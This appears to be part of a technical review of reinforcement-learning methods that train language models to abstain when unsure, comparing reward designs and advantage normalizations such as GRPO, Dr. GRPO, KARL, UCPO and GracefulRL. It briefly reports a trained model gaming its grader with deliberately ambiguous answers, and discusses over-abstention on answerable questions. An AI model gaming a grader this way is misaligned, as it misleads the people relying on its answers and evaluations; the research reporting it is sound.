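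### A grader can cause a collapse

Wei and colleagues normally used a large language model to judge whether an answer matched the reference. In one experiment, they changed only the grader, replacing this judge with simple matching rules during training. The trained model then abstained on 96.4% of the CRAG questions and got the remaining 3.6% wrong.

Matching rules can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the reference, so the model's accuracy looks lower than it is. The Llama model started at 53% accuracy on CRAG with retrieval. If a grader rejected 6% of the model's correct answers, measured accuracy would fall below 50%. At λ = 1, training would then favor abstaining on average.

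A language model can also grade poorly when it has to decide what counts as an abstention. Gao and colleagues found that the model they were training learned to avoid the penalty for errors by writing ambiguous responses, which the grader could count as correct if they contained the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. They fixed this by first searching the responses for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the rest to the grader.

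## Does another way of computing the advantage help?

GRPO's group normalization is one way to turn rewards into advantages. The table applies some others to the earlier group of eight (two correct answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers) at λ = 4. The last two rows also depend on the rest of the batch, which we assume holds three more groups of eight, one all correct, one all abstaining and one all wrong.

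| Subtract | Divide by | Each correct answer | Each abstention | Each wrong answer | In a uniform group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | Group standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.04 | +0.58 | −1.27 | 0 |
| Group mean | Nothing | +2.25 | +1.25 | −2.75 | 0 |
| Mean of the other seven | Nothing | +2.57 | +1.43 | −3.14 | 0 |
| Group mean | Batch standard deviation | +2.08 | +1.15 | −2.54 | 0 |
| Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | +0.95 | +0.49 | −1.36 | Same as in this group |

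The first four rows are multiples of one another, so this group pushes the model in the same direction under all four. They differ in how much weight they give this group relative to others, which is enough to move the threshold.

### Dropping the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation. This method, called Dr. GRPO for "GRPO Done Right", preserves the size of the penalty. As λ goes from 1 to 9, the advantage of a wrong answer in the example group goes from −0.88 to −5.88, compared with −1.12 to −1.29 under normalization. The average push also changes sign at the designed threshold t\*.

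Ordinary training needs this repair less because its rewards have only two levels. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that with more than two levels, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the direction of the expected update. Even so, the ternary reward doesn't need the repair at λ = 1, because the threshold is 0.5 with or without the division.

In a group of eight, the leave-one-out advantage (third row) is always 8/7 times the mean-centred one, so everything said here about mean-centred advantages also applies to it.

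Liu and colleagues objected to the division for a different reason. When nearly all the answers in a group have the same outcome, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. Bay and Yearick show that, for rewards of 1 and 0, the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO. A group of eight answers with four correct therefore produces a larger update than a group of eight with one correct, by a factor of 1.5 under GRPO and 2.3 under Dr. GRPO.

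They applied this to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. Each simulated question had its own adjustable success rate, and after 150 steps the hardest quarter had reached a success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. So dropping the division slows learning on questions with rare successes. *DisCO* (2025) points out that Dr. GRPO still gives more weight to questions of medium difficulty, because its updates shrink as the success rate approaches 0 or 1.

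Under the ternary reward, suppose a hard question yields only wrong answers and abstentions, while an easy question yields only correct answers and the same share of abstentions. GRPO gives the two groups updates of the same size. Without the division, the hard question's update is λ times as large, so at λ = 4 it pushes toward abstaining four times as strongly as the easy question's update pushes toward answering. This follows from how heavily the designer chose to penalize errors, but it matters for collapse.

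Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division of each response's contribution by its length. That division gives a token in a short response a larger update than a token in a long one, and abstentions are usually short. Suppose the model chooses whether to answer at its first token, an abstention takes 20 tokens and an answer takes 400. For the same advantages, the update to that choice is then about 17 times weaker at an answer rate of 1% than at 99%. This is because the rarer choice supplies most of the update, and at 1% the rarer choice is the longer response. A model trained with this division could therefore shift toward abstaining much faster than it could shift back. Liu and colleagues did not study abstention, so this is only a calculation from their formula.

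In ordinary training, skipping the normalization seems to do little harm. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company Mistral, compared normalizing within a group, normalizing within a minibatch and not normalizing, and found no significant difference in performance. For abstention, the most direct evidence is the earlier experiment by He, He and colleagues, in which the model stopped following the threshold stated in its prompt once they restored the division.

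### Normalizing over the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which often holds 1,024 responses or more. Every group shares the same divisor, so the penalty keeps its size relative to the other rewards, and hard questions get the same relative weight as with mean-centred advantages. For complex tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend first subtracting each group's own mean, which leaves the advantages at zero in groups where all responses earn the same reward.

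Their other version subtracts the batch mean, so uniform groups produce a signal, and it can work with a single answer per question. In the example batch the mean reward is −1.06, so every abstention gets +0.49, even if the model could have answered that question easily. Over many samples this roughly cancels out, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the expected update unchanged. But each update is noisier, since the trainer compares abstentions on easy questions with errors on hard ones. Hu and colleagues say this version works best with symmetric rewards such as −1 and 1, but the ternary reward is symmetric only at λ = 1.

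Hu and colleagues argue that group normalization is unstable because a standard deviation near zero makes the advantages explode. Group normalization magnifies tiny differences in reward, but in a group of eight no normalized advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65. Batch normalization has a much higher limit. Suppose a batch has 64 groups of eight and the model abstains in all but one of the 512 responses. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation gives that one answer an advantage of +21.2 if it is correct and −21.2 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty.

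Batch normalization therefore also erases the penalty in a run that has nearly collapsed, but only at answer rates below about 1 in 512, compared with about 1 in 8 for group normalization with eight samples. *Part I* (2025), an experimental comparison of training techniques, found that when nearly all rewards were the same, the tiny standard deviation amplified the advantages excessively, and that training was more stable without dividing by it.

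Hu and colleagues' own results are encouraging, though none involve abstention. After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO scored 95% on those problems and 0% on the following year's competition, while batch normalization scored 71% and 2.5%. When the model used Python tools on mathematics problems, the version with the group mean averaged 24.1% and GRPO averaged 22.6%.

### Adjusting the abstentions after normalization

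Pan and colleagues keep group normalization in TIAR (Trajectory-Informed Advantage Reweighting) and change only the advantage of abstentions. Their derivation assumes λ = 1. Let h be the group's hit rate, the share of its answers that are correct.

1. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − h and gives up an expected gain of h, so its net value is 1 − 2h.
2. Using 1 − 2h as the abstention reward runs into the coupling problem, because it weakens the signal from correct answers on hard questions.
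3. TIAR therefore leaves the abstention reward at 0 and computes the usual GRPO advantages. It then adds w(1 − 2h) to the advantage of each abstention. The weight w is 1 in the main experiments.

In the example group at λ = 1, h is 0.4, so each abstention goes from +0.16 to +0.36 and each correct answer stays at +1.44.

At λ = 4, the same formula raises the advantage of abstentions from +0.58 to +0.78. But it would discourage abstaining at any hit rate above 0.5, even though the designer's threshold is now 0.8. Repeating step 1 with a general penalty λ gives λ − (1 + λ)h, which is +2 for this group.

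The derivation counts one comparison twice. With an abstention reward of 0, abstaining already beats answering by 1 − 2h. Adding that amount again increases the margin without moving the threshold. On average, TIAR with w = 1 adds

p(1 − p)(2q − 1) × [1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)]

to the push on the log-odds of answering. Apart from the factor in square brackets, this is essentially the mean-centred push at λ = 1. That factor approaches zero as the answer rate falls, so TIAR does little for a model that has almost stopped answering.

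Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG. Their main measure is abstention F1, which combines the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of questions warranting abstention on which it abstained. As noted earlier, the coupled version averaged 0.76 points less accuracy and 0.15 more F1 than the plain ternary reward. Its accuracy was lower on 16 datasets and higher on six, while its F1 was higher on 13 and lower on 13.

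They did not compare the coupled version with TIAR directly. In a separate comparison, TIAR averaged 72.6% accuracy and the ternary reward 72.7%. But the ternary reward had averaged 67.1% in the first comparison, so averages from the two comparisons can't be compared directly. The F1 scores can't be either, because the ternary reward's 72.45 in the first comparison is higher than the best score in the second, which was TIAR's 71.9.

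TIAR's main result, the best F1 in five of six question categories, holds only if a win or a tie with either model counts. On the datasets chosen to represent the categories, TIAR led or tied in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen. Over the full benchmark, TIAR with Llama beat the ternary reward on F1 in 17 of 31 datasets, but coin tosses would produce at least 17 wins 36% of the time. Its accuracy was higher on 11 of 24 datasets.

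The results for different values of w suggest that the noise is large. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, accuracy was 54% at w = 0, 37% at 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small adjustment destabilizes training, but they trained each version only once, so variation between runs is a simpler explanation. The grades, which came from a language model, also matched human grades only 82.3% of the time. Average differences of 0.76 and 0.15 points are therefore too small to interpret. The algebra of the coupling problem is correct, but the experiments don't show that fixing the problem improves a model.

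### Separating abstentions from answers

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, separate the two kinds of response completely.

1. The trainer normalizes the rewards of correct and wrong answers among themselves, ignoring abstentions. In the example group, correct answers get +1.22 and wrong ones −0.82.
2. Each abstention gets the correct answers' advantage multiplied by a gain γ. If C, W and A are the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining responses, then γ = (1 − A) × W/(W + A) − A × C/(C + W). In the example γ is 0.16, so each abstention gets +0.20.
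3. The trainer discards any group that lacks either a correct or a wrong answer.

For small groups, Zeng and colleagues also average γ with the rest of the batch and stretch its range, which the example leaves out.

The penalty has no effect at all in this method. Step 1 involves only two reward values, so the gap between them cancels. The gain γ takes over the job of limiting abstention, because it falls as abstentions become more common and eventually turns negative. In a large group, it reaches zero at the following points. (These figures come from solving the formula for γ = 0.)

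| Accuracy when answering | Abstention rate at which γ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 90% | 22% |

The balance keeps abstention from reaching 100% on any question, but it also replaces the threshold rule. A learner with a separate answer rate for each question would abstain 22% of the time on questions where 90% of its answers are correct. With greedy decoding, it would abstain whenever its accuracy was below about 38%, and the designer could not change that threshold by adjusting λ.

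Ordinary GRPO gives abstentions a negative advantage only when the group's hit rate exceeds the designer's threshold, so the negative sign is what the designer asked for. Zeng and colleagues object to this sign, which appears as the model improves, and call it a bias.

They compared UCPO with GRPO at several fixed abstention rewards. The table gives their averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions. Precision is the share of answers that are correct. F1 here is a combined score that falls with both wrong answers and excessive abstention. It differs from the abstention F1 used for TIAR.

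| Training | Mathematics: precision | Mathematics: F1 | Multiple choice: precision | Multiple choice: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1/0 reward | 20.1% | 20.1 | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| GRPO, threshold 0.2 | 18.0% | 13.3 | 51.0% | 51.0 |
| GRPO, threshold 0.5 | 24.9% | 9.0 | 56.6% | 45.3 |
| GRPO, threshold 0.8 | 22.1% | 4.3 | 55.7% | 44.7 |
| UCPO | 28.5% | 22.7 | 58.6% | 43.1 |

In mathematics, the runs with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 reached 100% abstention during training, but UCPO did not. On multiple-choice questions, UCPO gave more reliable answers but had the lowest F1. Its precision there averaged 58.4% across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so its two-point lead over the 0.5 threshold is probably not just noise.

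Separating the advantages did not prevent over-abstention without the changing gain. When Zeng and colleagues kept the separate normalization but removed the gain, Llama abstained about 80% of the time on both mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With the full method, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics questions and 47% of the multiple-choice questions.

Models trained with UCPO also abstain on some questions worth attempting. On the MMLU-Redux2 questions where the UCPO-trained Qwen3-8B abstained, the same model trained with the 1/0 reward got 55% right. At λ = 1, answering those questions would have earned more than abstaining.

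A model that had already collapsed into abstaining would be hard to recover with UCPO. Step 3 discards any group with fewer than two answers, and if the model answers only 1% of the time, fewer than 0.3% of groups of eight have two or more. Step 3 also discards every group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, so questions the model never gets right give it no direct training to abstain.

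### Collapse and the scale of the rewards

Dropping the standard deviation from the advantage calculation restores the designed penalty but does not prevent collapse. Che and colleagues' full-model runs collapsed with leave-one-out advantages, and two other groups saw collapses with mean-centred advantages when the penalty was large.

Restoring the penalty can make recovery harder. In the earlier mix of 80% hard questions and 20% easy ones at λ = 4.5, the model has almost stopped answering but still answers easy questions about seven times as often as hard ones. With mean-centred advantages, the shared offset keeps falling unless that ratio is at least 17. At such low answer rates, group normalization acts as if the penalty were 1, which reduces the required ratio to about 2.2, so the offset would start to rise. The model would recover only because group normalization had weakened the designer's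 penalty, and it would also learn to answer questions on which its accuracy was between 0.5 and t\*. No one has tested this comparison in a language model.

Mean-centred advantages also depend on the scale of the rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive, while tiny ones can make them vanish. In the example group, raising λ from 1 to 9 makes a wrong answer's advantage almost seven times as large, so a learning rate that suited the first penalty may be too high for the second.

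A developer can divide all three rewards by 1 + λ, which fixes the gap between correct and wrong at 1 without changing the threshold. But then the signal that would get an abstaining model to answer again weakens as the penalty grows. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets an advantage of only +0.44 at λ = 1 and +0.09 at λ = 9.

The reward scale also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten changes this balance as much as dividing the KL coefficient by ten. An optimizer such as Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the whole update, but it can't undo a change in the balance between the rewards and the penalty.

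Dropping the division by the standard deviation can also keep a model from learning an extra reward. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, standard GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, accuracy was almost the same, at 29.3%, but the model never produced the right format. A developer who drops the division therefore has to recheck the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the size of any extra reward each time λ changes.

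## Does it help to change the reward by question or by stage of training?

The ternary reward gives the same reward for an abstention whether the model has no chance of answering the question or has almost learned the answer. This reward also stays the same throughout training. Several groups of researchers have instead made the reward depend on how the model is doing on each question, or on how far training has progressed.

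### KARL's rule

In KARL, Gao and colleagues use the sampled group to judge whether the model can answer the question.

1. If at least one response is correct, they treat the question as solvable. A correct answer earns +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
2. If no response is correct, they treat the question as unknown. An abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

KARL's abstention reward drops to its lowest value as soon as there is one correct answer, while the one that Pan and colleagues tried before TIAR falls gradually as the hit rate rises.

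The table gives the normalized advantages for three groups of eight, with those of the ternary reward at λ = 1 for comparison.

| Correct / abstaining / wrong | KARL: correct | KARL: abstaining | KARL: wrong | Ternary: correct | Ternary: abstaining | Ternary: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 3 / 5 | none | +1.29 | −0.77 | none | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 / 3 / 4 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
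| 2 / 3 / 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |

The first two groups differ by one lucky answer. If one of the five wrong answers had been correct, each abstention's advantage would have fallen from +1.29 to −0.38 under KARL, but only to +0.54 under the ternary reward, because one correct answer in five attempts is still well below the threshold of 0.5. If the model gets a question right in 5% of its responses, about a third of the groups of eight for that question will contain at least one correct answer.

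In the first group the two rewards produce identical advantages, although KARL assigns +1 to abstaining and the ternary reward assigns 0. The same is true of any group with only two kinds of response, because normalization removes the size of the gap between their rewards. KARL therefore differs from the ternary reward at λ = 1 only in groups that contain all three outcomes, where it stops distinguishing abstentions from errors.

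### The threshold KARL implies

KARL has no penalty to set, so its threshold comes from the group size. Suppose the model answers nearly every time, so that an abstention usually has seven answers beside it. It earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − q)⁷. The table shows the accuracy at which the abstention's average normalized advantage is zero. (These values come from a direct calculation, not from the paper.)

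| Group size | Threshold when the model nearly always answers | Threshold when it nearly always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.5 |

If a model starts out answering most questions, training therefore pushes it toward abstaining only on questions where its accuracy is quite low. Larger groups should make it abstain even less. Gao and colleagues' comparison of group sizes only partly supports this, because abstention fell when the group size increased from four to eight but not from eight to 16.

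### Two stages

Gao and colleagues found that wrong-and-abstain groups dominate early training, and KARL's rule alone leaves those groups unchanged. In the first half of training, they therefore use the binary reward for a random subset of questions and KARL's rule for the rest. In the second half, they use KARL's rule for every question.

In a group with a correct answer, the binary reward and KARL's rule give the same normalized advantages, because both treat abstentions as errors. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives no signal. So the first stage only removes the training signal from these groups for some of the questions, and the second stage restores it.

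Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions and varied the share of first-stage questions scored with the binary reward. The last column gives the average score at λ = 1.

| Binary share in the first stage | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (KARL's rule throughout) | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | +0.22 |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% | +0.20 |
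| 50% (their choice) | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +0.26 |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% | +0.26 |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% | +0.11 |
| 50%, with no second stage | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% | +0.19 |

The first row is close to the plain ternary reward's 34.9% correct and 53.6% abstaining, as expected from the algebra. The stages therefore contribute more than the rule does. A purely binary first stage is too extreme, for the reason given earlier.

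The middle rows do not follow a smooth pattern. Abstention rose from 35.5% to 47.0% between 25% and 75% binary, although a more binary mix should make the model abstain less. Differences of a few points between neighboring settings may be noise. The length of the first stage has a clearer effect. As it grew from a quarter of training to three quarters, correct answers rose from 40.6% to 43.9% and wrong answers from 18.5% to 24.0%.

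The method also avoided the early drop in accuracy that Gao and colleagues saw with the ternary reward, at all three batch sizes they tried. It worked about as well on hard training questions, which the starting model answered correctly only 10% of the time, giving 43.0% correct answers and 38.6% abstentions. They switched stages at a fixed point and left for future work a switch that depends on the model's performance.

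### Is KARL better than the ternary reward?

KARL raised the untrained Llama model's correct answers on NaturalQuestions from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7%. The comparison with the ternary reward is less clear, because KARL's models answer more questions and so get more right and more wrong. The next table shows the differences in percentage points, KARL minus ternary. The models were trained only on NaturalQuestions. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

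| Test | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | +7.8 | +5.2 | +14.4 | +19.1 |
| TriviaQA | +6.5 | +2.3 | +12.5 | +8.8 |
| BioASQ | +18.7 | +5.5 | +17.8 | +14.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | +8.1 | +0.9 | +3.6 | +2.3 |

At λ = 1, KARL scores higher than ternary training in seven of the eight cases. The exception is Qwen on NaturalQuestions, where KARL added more errors than correct answers. KARL's advantage shrinks as the penalty λ rises, and on NaturalQuestions the ternary-trained Llama scores higher once λ exceeds 1.5.

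Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a combined score that also penalizes frequent abstention. They report that KARL has the best score on every dataset, but in their results Qwen scores 91.1 on ARC-Challenge with the ternary reward and 89.4 with KARL.

### Labeling unknown questions in advance

For each group, KARL classifies the question as solvable or not from only eight responses. TruthRL's "knowledge-enhanced" variant uses the fixed labels described earlier, which come from 256 responses sampled before training. On questions labeled unknown, an abstention earns +1 and anything else earns −1. Wei and colleagues tried the labels with both the binary and the ternary reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieval. The table gives averages over four datasets. Truthfulness is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

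| Reward | Truthfulness | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4.5 | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Binary with labels | 11.7 | 50.0% | 38.3% |
| Ternary | 25.6 | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Ternary with labels | 23.2 | 42.1% | 18.9% |

The labels helped the binary reward and slightly hurt the ternary one. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels going out of date.

The advantages fit this explanation. With the binary reward, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions gives no signal, and the label restores one. The ternary reward already gives the same normalized advantages in such a group, so the label adds nothing there. With that reward, the label makes a difference only once the model finds a correct answer to a question labeled unknown. It then does harm, because the correct answer earns −1, whereas KARL would reward it. The two methods can't be compared directly, though, because Wei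 and colleagues' models differ from Gao and colleagues' in too many other ways.

### When one response changes another's reward

KARL's rule has a side effect that the ternary reward lacks. A single correct answer lowers the reward of every abstention in its group from +1 to −1, which also lowers the group mean that GRPO compares the correct answer's reward with.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out what GRPO optimizes in such cases. Take a response y in a group of G. Let own(y) be the reward it can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward that the other G − 1 responses can expect, given y. With mean-centred advantages, the average update reinforces y in proportion to

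own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1).

With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every y, so it has no effect. When ext(y) varies, GRPO favors responses that lower the other responses' rewards. The paper compares this to a tournament in which a response wins by scoring higher than the rest of its group.

The theorem requires only that a response's reward be a fixed function of that response and the others in the group, regardless of their order. KARL's rule meets this condition. The paper's more specific formulas do not apply to KARL, since they cover rewards built from comparisons between pairs or small sets of responses, such as diversity bonuses. The paper's experiments concern diversity and matching a target distribution. Gao and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, which the main theorem leaves out, so the theorem describes a version of KARL that only subtracts the mean.

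Consider a question on which 10% of responses are correct, 40% abstain and 50% are wrong, with groups of eight. The table shows how strongly three kinds of update would favor each response. (It applies the theorem to KARL's rule and leaves out a constant common to all three responses.)

| What the update follows | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response's own reward | +1.00 | −0.04 | −1.00 |
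| Own reward compared with the others' (GRPO) | +1.43 | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| The whole group's total reward | −1.98 | −0.04 | −1.00 |

GRPO's competition within the group helps here because it gives correct answers extra credit for lowering the reward for abstentions. The designer wants this, since a correct answer shows that abstaining was unnecessary. The paper instead recommends Team-GRPO, a method that follows the total reward. This would be a serious mistake for KARL, because it would rank a correct answer below a wrong one. KARL seems to be an exception to the paper's argument that a designer would never want to credit a response for lowering the others' rewards.

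The comparison within the group also lets a model that almost always abstains learn to answer again. In a group of seven abstentions and one correct answer, the correct answer gets +1 and the abstentions get −1, so the update favors answering. If the update instead compared each response's reward with a fixed baseline, it would do little to encourage answering, because abstentions would nearly always get +1, the most a correct answer can get.

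### Paying generously first, then tightening

Gao and colleagues switch stages halfway through training, whatever the model has learned by then. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a rule for when to switch. In their logic task, attempting a refutation has the higher expected reward when qr/b is above 1, where q is the model's current success rate and r is the reward for a successful refutation. They propose starting with a high r, so that the model keeps attempting refutations and gets better at them, and lowering r once q is high enough to keep the ratio above 1.

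The tests used two versions of the task. On the easier one, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, and its success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.87. The reward was then cut to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95 but gave the improved model 1.06. Over the next 100 steps, the model gave the right verdict on 89% to 99% of the statements that did not follow. In four runs that used the lower reward from the start, this accuracy fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering to 68–85%.

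On the harder version, the first phase rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, and the success rate rose from 66% to 77%. After the cut, three runs that had gone through this phase stayed at 67% or above and ended at 78–82%. Three runs without it fell to 4–15% and had recovered only to 20–47% after 160 steps.

Better refutations explain only part of the benefit. When the generous phase on the easier task randomly rewarded attempts, the success rate did not rise, and the model dipped to 29% after the cut but still ended at 83%. By then its verdicts on the statements that do follow had stabilized, and training on those statements no longer made it less likely to attempt refutations.

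Rewards can also be too generous. At a ratio of 3, two models trained to judge programs ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

These schedules have been tried only on logic problems, with mean-centred advantages. A similar schedule for abstention would start with a small λ and raise it while keeping it below q/(1 − q). The rise in accuracy in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics runs at λ = 0.59 would lift that limit from 2.3 to about 3.8. But the schedule also has to keep the model producing both answers and abstentions, and those runs ended with very few abstentions. At an abstention rate of 1%, only 8% of groups of eight would contain one, so the stricter phase would start with very few abstentions to reinforce.

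### Adjusting the reward during training

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, adjust the abstention reward continuously. Their method, AWA-RL, trains search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On this scale, the reward for abstaining equals the threshold t\*.

1. Before abstention training, they measure the success rate s on each question with a model trained without abstention. They count any rate below 0.05 as 0.05.
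2. The base reward for abstaining is 1 − s^γ. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ means less pay for abstaining.
3. During training, they compare the batch's abstention rate with a target, which is the average base reward over the batch. If the model abstains too often, the abstention reward moves toward −1. If it abstains too rarely, the reward moves toward +1.

At γ = 0.2, the preferred setting, the base reward for abstaining is 0.37 on a question with a 10% success rate and 0.13 on one with a 50% success rate. If the model's accuracy matches the earlier measurement, the model should answer when that accuracy is above about 25%.

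The correction in step 3 can make any answer, even a wrong one, earn more than abstaining. With a base reward of 0.37 and a target of 30%, this happens once the abstention rate passes about 49%. This discourages excessive abstention, but it also rewards guessing until the rate comes down. It can't help a model that has stopped answering entirely, because all responses in a group then get the same reward.

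The table compares AWA-RL with fixed abstention rewards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of questions that require combining several facts. In the "warm start" runs, the model first learned to imitate 5,000 search sessions by a stronger model.

| Start | Abstention reward | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Fixed at 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch | Fixed at 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
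| From scratch | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Warm start | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Warm start | Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Warm start | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Warm start | AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% |

The second row is surprising because a reward of 0.05 favors abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is below 5%, and Zhang and colleagues had even removed the questions that the model failed in every trial. But under group normalization, a tiny abstention reward has as much effect as a large one in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which can be enough to start a collapse.

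AWA-RL prevented that collapse. With a warm start, the fixed rewards did not collapse either, and AWA-RL's gain over them was smaller. Setting γ = 0.2 gave four points more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, at about the same error rate. The more cautious settings performed roughly the same, with γ = 0.5 giving 1.5 points more correct answers and 1.7 points more errors than a fixed reward of 0.4. Each comparison changes both the per-question reward and the batch correction, so it is not clear which of them helps.

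### Following the success rate can lose abstention

A simpler way to track progress is to keep the abstention reward at a fixed fraction of the model's current success rate. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this as a baseline in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, which studies "fallbacks" in general, including abstaining. In their maze task, a small network earns 1 for reaching a goal, c for reaching a nearby safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time.

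With leave-one-out advantages and a fixed c of 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.3 and above, it soon used only that square. Only 0.2, close to the network's initial success rate, preserved both behaviors, but learning then stalled. Letting c follow the success rate worked better in the maze.

In mathematics it failed in the other direction, and two models almost stopped abstaining. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did so around step 260. A 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 30% of its responses for a while, but its abstention rate fell below 0.5% around step 850, and it ended up wrong about 57% of the time.

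The threshold suggests why. If the reward for abstaining is always below the model's success rate, answering every question always has the higher average reward. A model that is poor at telling easy questions from hard ones will then drift toward answering all of them. The rule therefore protects against abstention collapse by making the model more likely to answer everything.

### Paying more for rare successes

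Arora and colleagues propose a different method, GracefulRL, which keeps c fixed and changes the objective. For each question it maximizes

(1 − c) log P(correct) + c log(1 − P(wrong)).

The logarithms make a success count for more when successes are rare. In a group with n_c correct answers and n_a abstentions, an abstention gets a credit of c/(n_c + n_a + ε). A correct answer gets that credit plus (1 − c)/(n_c + ε), and a wrong answer gets nothing. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean credit. The constant ε, which is 1 for language models, reduces noise.

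This changes the best policy as well as the route to it. For a model with accuracy q on a question, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives an answer rate of

p = (1 − c)/(1 − q),

or 1 if q is at least c. So the model should still always answer above the threshold c. Below it, the model should answer some of the time instead of never. At c = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the best answer rate is 29%. The objective accepts some errors in order to keep the model trying.

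Arora and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics with five values of c, each paired with a different instruction about how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a US competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when told to always attempt an answer and 8.9% of the time under the most cautious instruction, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. Under the most cautious instruction, the model therefore abstained on about three quarters of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

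At c = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the ordinary reward with leave-one-out advantages abstained on every training problem. With GracefulRL it answered 21% correctly and abstained on 58%.

In Minesweeper, where the safe option is to avoid mines without finishing the board, a fallback reward even raised the win rate. At c = 0.5 the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% at c = 0. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution led the model to safer positions that were easier to win from.

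They also prove that the gradient of the new objective does not vanish as the model approaches constant abstention, but the proof covers the exact gradient, not an estimate from a finite group. A group of only abstentions still gives zero advantages. This limitation shows up in the maze runs at c = 0.8, where GracefulRL collapsed into always taking the fallback with 16 or 32 attempts per update but kept some successes with 64.

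## Is it better to train a stated confidence than an abstention?

A model can express doubt without abstaining. During training it answers every question and reports a confidence c, its estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, and the reward scores both. Abstention is added only when people use the model, by software that shows "I don't know" in place of any answer whose c is below a chosen threshold.

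### A reward for honest confidence

The usual way to score a confidence is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is (Y − c)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, so the trainer subtracts it from the reward. The table shows the score for a model with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence c | Score if correct | Score if wrong | Average at q = 0.7 |
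|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

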